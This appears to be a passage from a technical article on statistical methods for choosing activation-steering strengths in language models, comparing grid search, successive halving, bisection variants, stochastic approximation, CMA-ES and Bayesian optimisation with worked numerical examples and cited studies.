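| Arad and colleagues, main experiment | 12 | 50 | Apparently the same 50 |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 20 | 15 | 5 others, in rotation |
| Shafran and Geva | 14 | 12 or 13 | 3 or 4 others, in rotation |

The same bias applies to the many things researchers choose besides the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned several settings of their feature-labelling method by looking at concept scores on one layer and seven of their eleven text collections. They held out the second layer and the other four collections. Cross-validating only the strength would not have protected them from over-tuning these settings.

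### Spending fewer answers on bad strengths

A grid tests the worst strength with as many answers as the best. In the example with five good strengths, nine of the 14 strengths score close to 0. This is obvious after a few answers, but testing them still takes up 64% of the budget. Successive halving, also known as sequential halving, corrects this by testing all the candidates briefly, dropping the worse half, and repeating with more answers for those that remain.

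With 14 strengths, four rounds are enough to get down to one. Dividing 140 answers equally among the rounds allows 35 per round. The survivors in this table are invented:

| Round | Strengths tested | New answers each | Answers used | Total per survivor | Standard error | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 14 | 2 | 28 | 2 | 0.30 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 7 | 0.16 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
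| 3 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 15 | 0.11 | 6, 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 17 | 34 | 32 | 0.08 | 7 |

In the first round, α = 12 survives because of two lucky answers, but five more answers eliminate it. The two finalists get 32 answers each, compared with 10 each in a grid. If their expected scores differ by 0.1, the better one wins about 82% of the time, compared with 70% for the grid. The procedure uses 129 answers, and the remaining 11 can go to the finalists.

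For the example with five good strengths, the procedures compare as follows. The last row is a rough estimate.

| | Answers used to choose | Chance of picking the best | Average expected score of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 5 prompts per strength | 70 | 45% | 0.93 |
| Grid, 10 prompts per strength | 140 | 54% | 0.95 |
| Successive halving | 129 | about 70% | about 0.97 |

The method is most likely to go wrong in the first round. If the best strength succeeds on only 30% of prompts, as may well happen with a fixed vector, two answers both score 0 about half the time. The best strength then ties with the useless ones and can be eliminated before the larger rounds. It is safer to start with more answers, for example by giving each remaining strength 4, 4, 6 and 16 new answers in the four rounds. This uses exactly 140 answers and still gives each finalist 30. It also reduces the chance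 that a 30% strength scores 0 throughout the first round from 49% to 24%. If several strengths tie at 0, it is sensible to keep those next to a strength that scored above 0.

All strengths that survive a round should be tested on the same new prompts, for the same reason as in a grid. The winner's score is still biased upwards because each round favours strengths with lucky scores, so the reported score should again come from fresh prompts.

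### Finding the best of several noisy options

Successive halving is one solution to a problem called best-arm identification, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A player faces several machines with unknown average payouts and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Here a machine is a strength and a pull is one scored answer. Only the final choice matters, not the payouts during the search. In the better-known bandit problem, the player wants to win as much as possible along the way. This leads to different methods, because such a player will avoid machines that look bad even when testing them would be informative.

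The problem has two versions. With a fixed budget, the player has a set number of pulls and tries to minimise the chance of a mistake. With fixed confidence, the player continues until the chance of a mistake is below some limit, such as 5%. An experimenter limited to 140 answers has a fixed budget.

A common measure of difficulty is

$$H = \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where Δ_i is the gap between the expected scores of the best option and option i. The number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to H times the variance of a score. Suppose one rival is 0.1 worse than the best strength and the other 12 are 0.5 worse. The close rival contributes 100 to H, and the other 12 together contribute 48. Most of the effort should therefore go into a single comparison, but a grid gives 12 of its 14 shares to the easy rivals.

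H also overstates the difficulty of choosing a steering strength. As two strengths get closer in quality, H goes to infinity, even though the choice between them matters less. A more sensible goal is to find any strength within, say, 0.05 of the best.

Language-model researchers have used these methods to choose prompts. In *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) treat each candidate prompt as an arm. Each pull runs the model with that prompt on a randomly drawn task input and scores the output. With a fixed budget, they use sequential halving and a related method that can reject a candidate at any time. For large collections of prompts, they use numerical representations of the text to share information between similar prompts.

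Choosing a strength has the same structure as choosing a prompt, with a noisy score for each trial and a limited budget. It should be easier, because strengths are numbers and nearby ones usually have similar effects, while similarity between prompts is harder to define. Still, no published study appears to have used successive halving or another best-arm method to choose a steering strength.

### When a plain grid is good enough

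One good reason grids remain popular is speed. If a GPU can generate all 140 answers at once, a grid takes as long as the longest answer, plus grading. Successive halving has to wait for the judge after each of the first three rounds, but it keeps most of the advantage of parallel generation because it runs four short rounds instead of 140 separate steps.

A grid also shows the whole curve, including whether the score has one hump or two, whether the peak is at the edge of the list, and how quickly quality collapses beyond the peak. This would help with false peaks like the one in the experiment on evil with Gemma 3 1B. If an experimenter later decides to require a coherence of 80, they can apply the new rule to the stored grades, whereas successive halving may have dropped the relevant strengths after two answers.

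A coarse grid loses little when only one strength is being tuned. A smooth curve is roughly quadratic near its peak. If the score drops by 0.1 one unit away from the peak, then with grid steps of 1, the nearest grid point is at most half a unit from the peak and scores at most 0.025 below it. Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of answers, so it is better to use additional answers to test more prompts than to test a finer grid. By the same calculation, a narrow peak needs smaller steps.

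The work grows in proportion to the number of strengths. Shafran and Geva compare eight kinds of direction, counting five variants of their own method, on 50 concepts at five layers of four models. With 14 strengths and 16 openings, this requires about 1.8 million short answers. Grading can be just as demanding. Arad and colleagues spent $65 on scoring their AxBench answers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If this covered three grades for each of five test answers per feature, across 1,000 features, a grade cost about 0.4 cents. They chose strengths by counting words and measuring perplexity. Using Claude to choose strengths too would have added 210,000 grades and roughly $900.

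Several strengths at once are a much bigger problem. Testing 14 values for each of m vectors takes 14^m combinations. With 10 answers per combination, and the 4.5 GPU-minutes per 100 answers that Robertson and colleagues needed for Gemma 3 27B, the cost is:

| Vectors | Combinations | Answers | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 140 | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 196 | 1,960 | 1.5 hours |
| 3 | 2,744 | 27,440 | 21 hours |
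| 4 | 38,416 | 384,160 | 12 days |

Successive halving doesn't solve this, because its first round still has to test every combination at least once. With four vectors, that takes 38,416 answers before it can eliminate anything.

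## Can the strength be found by stepwise adjustment?

A stepwise search over the strengths of several vectors skips most of the combinations that a grid would test. It starts from one setting and uses the latest scores to decide where to move, without trying to learn the whole curve of score against strength. A noisy score can send it the wrong way, and some methods recover from this much better than others.

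### Bisection to a target coherence

With one strength and a target to hit, the simplest stepwise search is bisection. Heyman and Vandeputte use it to reach their coherence target of 80. Since coherence generally falls as α grows, each test shows whether to go higher or lower:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 10.
2. Steer at the midpoint and measure the average coherence.
3. If coherence is above the target, the model can take stronger steering, so the midpoint becomes the lower end of the interval. Otherwise it becomes the upper end.
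4. Repeat until the interval is narrower than 0.01.

Ten halvings reduce the interval from 10 to 0.0098. The algorithm measures coherence once more before it checks the width, so a complete run makes eleven tests. Each test samples 10 answers to each of 20 questions, so a complete run samples 2,200 answers.

In the last step, Heyman and Vandeputte estimate the trait score at exactly the target coherence of 80. They interpolate between the two tests with coherence immediately above and below the target. If one test had a coherence of 82 and a trait score of 60, and the other had a coherence of 77 and a trait score of 70, the estimated trait score at 80 is 64.

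The later halvings add little. Suppose coherence drops by 10 points per unit of α near the target, and the coherence of single answers has a standard deviation of 25 points. An average over 200 answers then has a standard error of 1.8 points, which corresponds to 0.18 units of α. After six halvings the interval is narrower than that, so noise determines the outcome of most remaining comparisons. This has little effect on the result because the remaining strengths are nearly the same. But the last seven tests all lie within about 0.3 of the crossing and contain 1,400 answers, while the interpolation uses only two of those tests. Fitting a line through all seven would give a more precise result.

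Bisection works best when there is no noise. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses it to match a target KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of output probabilities is from another. For each input, the search can try nine strengths on a grid and then up to 12 bisection points. When KL divergence is computed directly from the model's probabilities, without sampling text, measuring the same strength twice gives the same number.

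### One wrong comparison is permanent

Bisection never returns to a half it has discarded. Suppose an experimenter has 140 answers and spends 14 on each of ten tests. Assume the true crossing is at α = 4, with the same slope and noise as before. The first test, at α = 5, has an expected coherence of 70 with a standard error of 6.7 points. There is therefore a 7% chance that the measured average exceeds 80, in which case bisection discards the half that contains the crossing.

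If that happens, the search throws away everything below 5. It then tests 7.5, 6.25, 5.63 and so on, finds them all too strong, and closes in on 5. The later comparisons are all correct, and the interval shrinks to a hundredth of a unit, but the chosen strength has a coherence of 70 instead of 80. A result right next to an early midpoint is therefore a warning sign, and that midpoint is worth testing again.

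Heyman and Vandeputte avoid this problem by using 200 answers per test. In this example, an error of 10 points would be more than five standard errors.

### Probabilistic bisection

Probabilistic bisection never discards either half. It keeps a probability distribution over where the crossing might be, and each comparison shifts some probability from one side to the other. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation*, describe the basic version, in which each comparison is correct with a known probability p. The search always tests the median of the current distribution. If the result points upwards, the density f changes to

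$$f_{n+1}(\alpha) = \begin{cases} 2p\,f_n(\alpha) & \text{above the tested strength}\\ 2(1-p)\,f_n(\alpha) & \text{below it}\end{cases}$$

and if the result points downwards, the two factors swap places.

In the example with the crossing at 4, let p = 0.7 and start with a uniform distribution from 0 to 10. The first comparison is wrong again:

| Strength tested | Result | Probability that the crossing is below 5 | Next test |
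|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Higher (wrong) | 30% | 6.43 |
| 6.43 | Lower | 42% | 5.41 |
| 5.41 | Lower | 59% | 4.25 |

Two correct comparisons are enough to bring the search back below 5.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used this method on real steering strengths. They tested whether a model pushed off topic by steering will correct itself, for instance by writing "wait, that's not right" and starting again. Weak steering doesn't push the model off topic, and very strong steering leaves it unable to recover, so they looked for the strength at which the first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average. They ran a separate probabilistic bisection for each autoencoder feature.

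First attempts averaged 26.3 over 4,877 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, fairly close to the calibration target. With strengths tuned separately for each feature, 7.4% of answers contained more than one attempt. When McKenzie and colleagues applied the same strength to every feature, the rate was at most 2.7% across the ten strengths they tried, because a shared strength was too high for some features and too low for others.

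### Two difficulties with signs

McKenzie and colleagues report that scores were bimodal, with most answers either on topic or completely derailed. A search that only records whether each answer scores above or below the target can then settle on the wrong strength. Suppose the target is an average of 30, answers on topic score 90, and derailed ones score 0. The average is 30 when a third of the answers are on topic. At that strength, two thirds of the answers score below 30, so the search weakens the steering more often than it strengthens it. It settles where half the answers are on topic and the average is 45.

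Frazier and colleagues' guarantee requires each comparison to be more likely right than wrong. Normally distributed noise meets this condition, but the noise here does not. Comparing the average of many answers with the target largely solves the problem.

The other difficulty is that p is neither known nor constant. Close to the crossing, the expected score nearly equals the target, and a comparison is little better than a coin toss. Frazier and colleagues solve this by repeating the comparison at the same strength. They add 1 for every "higher" and subtract 1 for every "lower", and stop when the absolute value of the total after m comparisons reaches

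$$k_m = \sqrt{2m\,\big(\ln(m+1) - \ln\gamma\big)}$$

The direction is then wrong with probability at most γ/2. With γ = 0.4, the bound is 20%, so the search can safely update its distribution with p = 0.7.

Even at this modest level of confidence, the test needs at least six comparisons, and it can finish in six only if they all agree. If single comparisons are correct 80% of the time, it typically needs about 23. If they are correct 60% of the time, it needs about 340, so one test near the crossing could need more than twice a budget of 140 answers. An experimenter with a small budget should cap the number of repetitions, although this gives up the guarantee.

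Later versions estimate p during the search instead. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) allows p to vary with the tested point, and *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (2018) estimates p using results from nearby points. The second method suits steering because neighbouring strengths have similar expected scores.

### Moving in proportion to the error

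Researchers have used both kinds of bisection to choose steering strengths, and Robertson and colleagues have used a form of Bayesian optimisation. No one appears to have published a study that uses stochastic approximation or evolution strategies for this purpose, so the support for those two methods comes from general theory and results on other problems.

Stochastic approximation goes back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. They considered an experiment whose expected response is a monotone function of some level, and showed how to choose successive levels that approach the one with a desired response. For a target coherence τ, the update is

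$$\alpha_{n+1} = \alpha_n + a_n\,(s_n - \tau)$$

where s_n is the coherence of an answer generated at strength α_n. If the answer is more coherent than the target, the strength goes up, and the size of the step depends on how far the score is from the target. The standard conditions on the step sizes are

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} a_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} a_n^2 < \infty$$

The first condition ensures that the steps can add up to any distance, so the search doesn't stall before it reaches the crossing. The second ensures that they shrink quickly enough for the noise to average out. The usual choice is a_n = a/n. Constant steps fail the second condition, so α keeps fluctuating around the crossing.

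Take a target of 80, a = 0.1, and a start at α = 5:

- The first answer scores 95, so α rises by 0.1 × 15 to 6.5.
- The second scores 35, so α falls by 0.05 × 45 to 4.25.
- The third scores 88, so α rises by 0.033 × 8 to 4.52.

At the right strength, the scores average 80 and the expected step is zero, whether the individual scores cluster around 80 or are a mixture of 95s and 20s. The method therefore targets the correct average using one answer per step, which sign-based bisection cannot do when scores are bimodal.

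The best value of a is 1 divided by the steepness of the curve, here 1/10. With this value, the typical error after 140 answers is about 25/(10√140) = 0.21 units of strength, or 2 points of coherence. If the experimenter overestimates the steepness by a factor of three, the steps are too small, and about 14% of the starting error remains after 140 answers even without noise. Taking larger steps and averaging the strengths tried late in the search makes the result less sensitive to the choice of a.

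Frazier and colleagues prove that, as the total number of answers T grows, the error of probabilistic bisection shrinks at a rate arbitrarily close to the 1/√T rate of Robbins–Monro. They still see a use for probabilistic bisection, partly because it needs less tuning and its distribution shows where the crossing is likely to be. Neither advantage depends on very large samples, so with 140 answers these advantages may matter more than the difference in rates.

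One published steering problem has the form that Robbins and Monro studied. *Training-Free Instruction TTS Gender Bias Calibration Using Model-Adaptive Steering* (2026) steers speech-generating models, aiming for a classifier to label the voice female as often as male. Each clip scores 1 or 0, so the target average is 0.5. The paper calibrates the strength on 500 prompts. For most models, it starts with nine values from −2.5 to 2.5, which requires 4,500 clips, and then tries a finer grid near parity if necessary.

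A Robbins–Monro search could use one clip per step. If the share of female voices changes by 20 percentage points per unit of strength, 500 clips would find the strength that gives a 50% share to within about 0.11 units. The grid has the advantage of testing every strength on all five groups of prompts, such as careers and personas, which shows whether a strength that balances the total leaves some groups unbalanced.

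### Climbing towards a maximum

If the goal is to maximise the expected score, there is no target to compare a score with. A score of 1.2 doesn't show whether α is too low or too high. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published a method for this case in 1952, which Weisstein, in *Robbins-Monro Stochastic Approximation*, describes as a finite-difference version of Robbins–Monro. It tests one strength on either side of the current one and moves in the direction of the better score:

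$$\alpha_{n+1} = \alpha_n + a_n\,\frac{s(\alpha_n + c_n) - s(\alpha_n - c_n)}{2c_n}$$

The half-width c_n must shrink to zero, because a wide comparison gives a biased slope if the curve bends unevenly. It must not shrink too fast, because the formula divides the noise by it. The usual conditions are

$$\sum a_n = \infty, \qquad \sum a_n c_n < \infty, \qquad \sum \frac{a_n^2}{c_n^2} < \infty$$

and steps of a/n with half-widths of c/n^{1/6} satisfy them all.

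Suppose the search is at α = 5 and the peak is at 6, with an expected score that falls by 0.1 one unit from the peak. The true slope at 5 is 0.2. The experimenter tests 4.5 and 5.5 with one answer each, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.43, as they did for FLAS. The standard deviation of the slope estimate is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.43^2 + 0.43^2}}{2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.61$$

This is three times the slope itself, and the estimate has the wrong sign 37% of the time. Reducing its standard error to 0.1 would take 37 pairs, or 74 answers, so a single step would use more than half the budget.

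The step size can also amplify errors in the estimated slope. With the exact slope of 0.2, a step size of a = 5 would move the search by 5 × 0.2 = 1, straight to the peak. But it would also turn a typical slope error of 0.61 into a jump of about 3 units, which could easily land in a region where every answer scores 0. Small steps avoid such jumps but slow the search.

Testing strengths that are further apart makes the slope estimate much more reliable. With a half-width of 2, its standard deviation falls to 0.15, and its sign is right about 91% of the time if the curve stays quadratic over that range. But if the hump is narrow and peaks halfway between the two strengths, both could score 0. The estimated slope would then be 0, as it would be where steering has no effect. Testing both strengths on the same prompts reduces the noise without this risk.

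Even with the best choice of steps and half-widths, the error in α shrinks only as the inverse cube root of the number of answers. Halving the error takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times for Robbins–Monro. The search is therefore easier when the goal can be expressed as a target, such as a coherence of 80, than when it is to maximise a combined score.

### Many strengths at once

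With m strengths, the Kiefer–Wolfowitz method has to test each one separately, which takes 2m evaluations per step. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall developed in the 1980s and 1990s, needs only two. It tosses a coin for every strength to get a list Δ of +1s and −1s, shifts all the strengths at once, and estimates the slope for strength i as

$$\hat g_i = \frac{s(\alpha + c\Delta) - s(\alpha - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}$$

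The two scores are the same for every i, and only the sign Δ_i differs. A single estimate is therefore crude, but the errors cancel over many coin tosses. Suppose there are two strengths with true slopes of 0.2 and −0.1. Without noise, the possible results are:

| Shift | Estimated slopes |
|---|---|
| Both strengths in the same direction | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| The two strengths in opposite directions | 0.3 and −0.3 |
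| Average | 0.2 and −0.1 |

When scores are noisy, SPSA can estimate slopes more precisely than testing each strength separately, because every answer contributes to every slope estimate. Suppose there are ten strengths, each with a slope of 0.2, and a budget of 20 answers. Testing the strengths separately leaves one pair of answers for each, which gives each slope estimate a standard deviation of 0.61. SPSA can use the same 20 answers to test ten random shifts of all the strengths together. Noise in the scores and interference from the other nine strengths then each contribute 0.19 to the standard deviation of each estimate, and combine to give 0.27.

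This calculation assumes that the score changes in a nearly straight line over the whole shift. Moving ten strengths by 0.5 each gives a shift of length 1.6, and if several of the vectors point in similar directions, their combined effect can make the model produce gibberish. The half-width should therefore be smaller than for a single strength, which brings back some of the noise. With only one strength, SPSA tests the same two points as Kiefer–Wolfowitz and has no advantage.

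### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy moves a whole cloud of settings instead of a single point. The best-known version is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. In each generation, it draws a population of λ candidates from a normal distribution,

$$\alpha_i \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal N(0, C), \qquad i = 1,\dots,\lambda$$

where m is the centre of the cloud, σ its overall size and C a covariance matrix that determines its shape. It scores the candidates, ranks them, and moves m to a weighted average of the better ones. It also changes C so that the next generation spreads out more in the directions that worked, and enlarges or shrinks σ depending on whether recent moves kept going the same way.

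Here is one generation for two strengths, with a cloud centred on (4, 4):

| Candidate | Strengths | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1, 3.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 4.6, 2.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 4.9, 4.8 | 0.6 |
| D | 3.2, 3.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 3.6, 4.7 | 0.3 |
| F | 2.9, 5.0 | 0.2 |

With equal weights for the top three, the new centre is (4.87, 3.63). A and B both raised the first strength and lowered the second, so the next cloud of samples stretches in that direction.

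Only the order of the candidates' scores matters, so doubling every score would change nothing. There is no need to estimate a slope or match a step-size sequence to the score's scale. Noise can still change the order. With one answer per candidate and a standard deviation of 0.43, C outscores A about 31% of the time, and even F outscores A about 12% of the time.

Giving each candidate ten answers reduces the chance that C beats A to 6%, but each generation then takes 60 answers, so 140 answers are enough for only two generations. The alternative is to use a larger population, which makes the new centre an average over more candidates. A candidate that ranks too high by luck then has less influence, and the additional answers also explore new settings. An experimenter can check whether either change is needed by scoring some candidates twice and seeing how much their ranks differ.

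The ranking becomes less reliable as the candidates get closer together. If the score falls by 0.1 one unit from the peak, and the candidates all lie within 0.3 units of it, their expected scores differ by less than 0.01. The ranking is then essentially random, and the centre of the candidates drifts. The final centre is therefore a better value to report than the highest-scoring candidate, which probably had lucky answers.

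With only one strength to tune, C is a single number with no shape to learn, so much of CMA-ES goes unused. The method is more useful when several vectors interact. For example, two vectors that push the model in nearly the same direction may work well as long as their strengths add up to about 8. The good settings then form a narrow diagonal ridge, and CMA-ES can stretch its cloud of samples along it.

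Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, used CMA-ES to adapt RoBERTa, an older model for classifying text, without access to its gradients. They searched over 500 numbers, which a fixed random matrix expanded into the embeddings of a 50-token prompt. With 20 candidates per generation, their budget of 8,000 calls to the model allowed 400 generations. But every call used all the training examples, so the same setting always had the same loss. Their success shows that CMA-ES can handle 500 dimensions, but not that it can do so with noisy scores.

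### A comparison on robot policies

A more relevant test comes from robotics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, November 2026) compares CMA-ES with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients to make the actions in above-average attempts more likely. The goal was to make a simulated robot arm carry objects higher without failing its tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model controlled the arm from camera images and written instructions.

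Tcheng and Zhu froze the model and trained small adapters rather than tuning activation strengths. The adapters change the model's weights using 8 to 384 adjustable numbers. Tcheng and Zhu trained them on two tasks and used eight others to check what the robot could still do.

CMA-ES used a simplified covariance matrix C that adapts the spread of each number separately. Each generation had 24 candidates, and each candidate made five attempts at each training task. A run lasted 128 generations, or 256 for the two largest adapters, so the shorter runs took 30,720 attempts. A candidate's score was its average carrying height over successful attempts, minus a penalty if its success rate was below 90%. This penalty is noisy because each candidate made only ten attempts. A candidate with a true success rate of exactly 90% has about a 26% chance of failing at least twice, which lowers its score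 by at least one point.

CMA-ES still found large effects. With 256 adjustable numbers, it raised the carrying height by 120 mm on one training task and 135 mm on the other, with a success rate of 92%. GRPO raised the height by 85 mm and 44 mm, with a success rate of 93%. But the success rate on the other eight tasks fell from 96% to 24% with CMA-ES and to 54% with GRPO.

Tcheng and Zhu then scaled each trained update down, which recovered much of the lost ability. The table shows the gain in carrying height on the training tasks, in units of about 22 mm, after they scaled each update until success on the other tasks was 75%.

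| Adjustable numbers | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 256 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | **0.36** | **0.62** | **1.00** | **1.09** | **1.13** | 1.37 | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| GRPO | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.91 | **1.78** | **2.33** | **1.97** |

CMA-ES does better with up to 96 numbers to adjust, and GRPO does better with 128 or more. Tcheng and Zhu argue that this is because CMA-ES relies on ranking random changes, which becomes less informative when there are more numbers to adjust, while GRPO can give credit to individual actions.

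The exact crossover point is uncertain because each configuration had only one training run and CMA-ES used between 2.4 and 4.8 times as many attempts as GRPO. CMA-ES was still faster, averaging 4.6 hours per run compared with 7.8 for GRPO, because it doesn't compute gradients.

A search over steering strengths would usually involve far fewer than 96 numbers, which favours CMA-ES, but the budget would also be far smaller. With 140 answers, a population of 24 would complete fewer than six generations, even if each candidate were scored on only one answer.

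Tcheng and Zhu included activation steering as a baseline, clamping 20 neurons to a fixed value. With a value of 10, the robot carried objects slightly lower on the training tasks, and success on the other eight tasks fell to 63%. With a value of 20, the robot failed almost every attempt. They tried no values below 10 and didn't use either optimiser to search for a better one, so a weaker intervention might have worked.

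## How does Bayesian optimisation work with one answer per trial?

A stepwise search uses each answer for a move or two and then mostly forgets it. Bayesian optimisation keeps every answer. It fits a surrogate model, which is a cheap statistical estimate of J(α) at every strength, and uses that estimate to decide what to test next:

1. Generate one answer at each of a few strengths spread over the interval.
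2. Fit the surrogate to all the scores so far.
3. Rate every strength with an acquisition rule, a formula for how useful a test there would be, and pick the highest-rated one.
4. Generate and score one answer at that strength, then return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, choose the final strength from the surrogate.

### A probability distribution over curves

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. Ament, Daulton and colleagues (2023), in *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization*, put its popularity down to its good estimates of uncertainty and its ability to learn from few data points. It treats the unknown curve J as random and gives its values at any list of strengths a joint normal distribution. The experimenter starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believe before seeing any scores. It has a mean μ₀, a standard deviation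 σ₀ and a kernel, which sets how closely the values at two strengths go together. A common kernel is the RBF (radial basis function):

$$k(\alpha,\alpha') = \sigma_0^2\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\alpha-\alpha')^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

The length scale w determines how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With w = 2, the expected scores have a correlation of 0.88 at strengths one unit apart and 0.14 at strengths four units apart. With w = 0.5, the correlation is 0.14 at strengths only one unit apart.

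Each observed score is the expected score plus noise:

$$s_i = J(\alpha_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

After n scores, the distribution of J(α) is still normal. This updated distribution is the posterior, and its mean and variance are

$$\mu(\alpha) = \mu_0 + \mathbf k^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf s-\mu_0), \qquad u^2(\alpha) = \sigma_0^2 - \mathbf k^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf k$$

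Here **s** is the list of scores, **k** lists the kernel values between α and each tested strength, K holds those between every pair of tested strengths, and I is the identity matrix. The mean μ(α) is the surrogate's estimate of J(α), and u(α) is the standard deviation around it.

### What one answer changes

With n answers, all at the same strength, the formula for the mean becomes simple. The estimate moves from the prior mean towards the average score by the fraction

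$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

With a prior standard deviation of 0.3 and a noise standard deviation of 0.43, as for FLAS, one answer moves the estimate 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.185) = 33% of the way from the prior mean to that answer's score. Ten answers move it 83% of the way to their average score. The estimate's standard deviation drops from 0.30 to 0.25 after one answer and to 0.12 after ten.

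Now suppose the prior mean is 0.5, the length scale is 2, and a single answer at α = 6 scores 1.2. The estimates at other strengths move too:

| Strength | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with J(6) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| New estimate | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

If the next answer, at α = 7, scores 0, the estimates become 0.58 at 6 and 0.52 at 7. The raw scores differ by 1.2, but the estimates differ by only 0.06, because such a steep drop between neighbouring strengths is very unlikely under the kernel and noise is a better explanation. In the estimate at 6, the answer from 7 has a weight of 21%, nearly as much as the 27% for the answer from 6 itself.

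This sharing makes one answer per trial workable. Ten answers at ten strengths between 5.1 and 6.9 leave a standard deviation of 0.129 at α = 6, compared with 0.124 for ten answers at exactly 6. Spreading the answers out loses almost no precision at α = 6 and also gives some information about the slope.

All of this depends on the length scale and the noise level, which the experimenter rarely knows. The standard approach chooses the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed scores under the Gaussian process. With 20 single answers, this can go wrong because the same jagged scores could come from a wiggly curve with little noise or a smooth curve with a lot of noise, and the fit may settle on the wiggly one. Estimating the noise in a small pilot and then keeping that estimate fixed removes much of the ambiguity.

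### Expected improvement

The best-known acquisition rule is expected improvement. Let s\* be the best value so far. Testing α is worthwhile to the extent that J(α) might exceed s\*, and the rule averages the possible gain over the posterior:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\alpha) = \mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,J(\alpha)-s^*)\big] = (\mu-s^*)\,\Phi(z)+u\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\mu-s^*}{u}$$

Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. A strength can have a high expected improvement because its estimate is high or because the estimate is uncertain. If s\* is 0.9, a strength with an estimate of 0.8 ± 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.008, and one with 0.7 ± 0.3 has 0.045. The second has a lower estimate but a better chance of being well above 0.9.

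Without noise, s\* is the highest score observed. *Thinking inside the box* (2022), a tutorial on Bayesian optimisation, credits Močkus with proposing the rule in 1975. It reports that the rule works well in practice, especially without noise, but that more sophisticated rules perform better when evaluations are noisy.

With single answers, the highest score is mostly luck. Suppose some answer has scored a perfect 2.0. The strength with the best estimate is α = 7, at 0.9 ± 0.2, and nobody has tested near α = 11, where the estimate is 0.5 ± 0.3. The rating of each strength depends on what it has to beat:

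| Value to beat | Rating of α = 7 | Rating of α = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, the highest score | 0.0000000007 | 0.000000016 |
| 0.9, the highest estimate | 0.080 | 0.013 |
| The unknown J(7) | 0 | 0.024 |

Neither strength can reach an expected score of 2.0, so the criterion in the first row mostly rewards uncertainty. Its value for α = 11 is about 25 times higher than the other strength's, and the search will keep moving to unexplored regions.

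Another option is to use the highest estimate instead. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, found that this "plug-in" fix often makes the tests cluster and explores too little. The second row of the table suggests why. Strength 7 gets a high rating because its expected score might exceed 0.9, but 0.9 is only the current estimate of that same score. If J(7) turns out to be 1.1, the experimenter has learned that strength 7 is better than estimated but hasn't found a better strength.

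### Noisy expected improvement

Letham and colleagues instead average over what the expected scores of the tested strengths might be. To rate a new strength, their method takes these steps:

1. Draw one plausible set of expected scores for all the tested strengths from the posterior.
2. Pretend that these values are exact, and take the highest as s\*.
3. Compute ordinary expected improvement for the new strength, given those values.
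4. Repeat with many draws and average the results.

BoTorch, a widely used software library, computes the same quantity by drawing the new strength along with the tested ones. Here are four invented draws for a search that has tested 5, 6 and 7 and is considering 8:

| J(5) | J(6) | J(7) | J(8) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
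| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rating of strength 8 is the average, 0.075. A lucky 2.0 is no longer the value to beat, because the draws come from the smoothed estimates. The last row of the earlier table uses the same idea, with J(7) as the only competitor and with independent errors.

Noisy expected improvement gives every tested strength a rating of 0, since a strength can't beat the best of a set that includes it. The method therefore never repeats a strength, but it does test close neighbours, which reduces the uncertainty in nearly the same way as a repeat would.

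Letham and colleagues compared noisy expected improvement with plug-in expected improvement and two methods from another software package. They used four artificial problems with two to six parameters, running each problem 100 times with 50 evaluations per run. Noisy expected improvement had the best results overall, though one other method matched it on one problem. The plug-in version used the same Gaussian process and optimiser, so the difference between the two came from how they handle noise.

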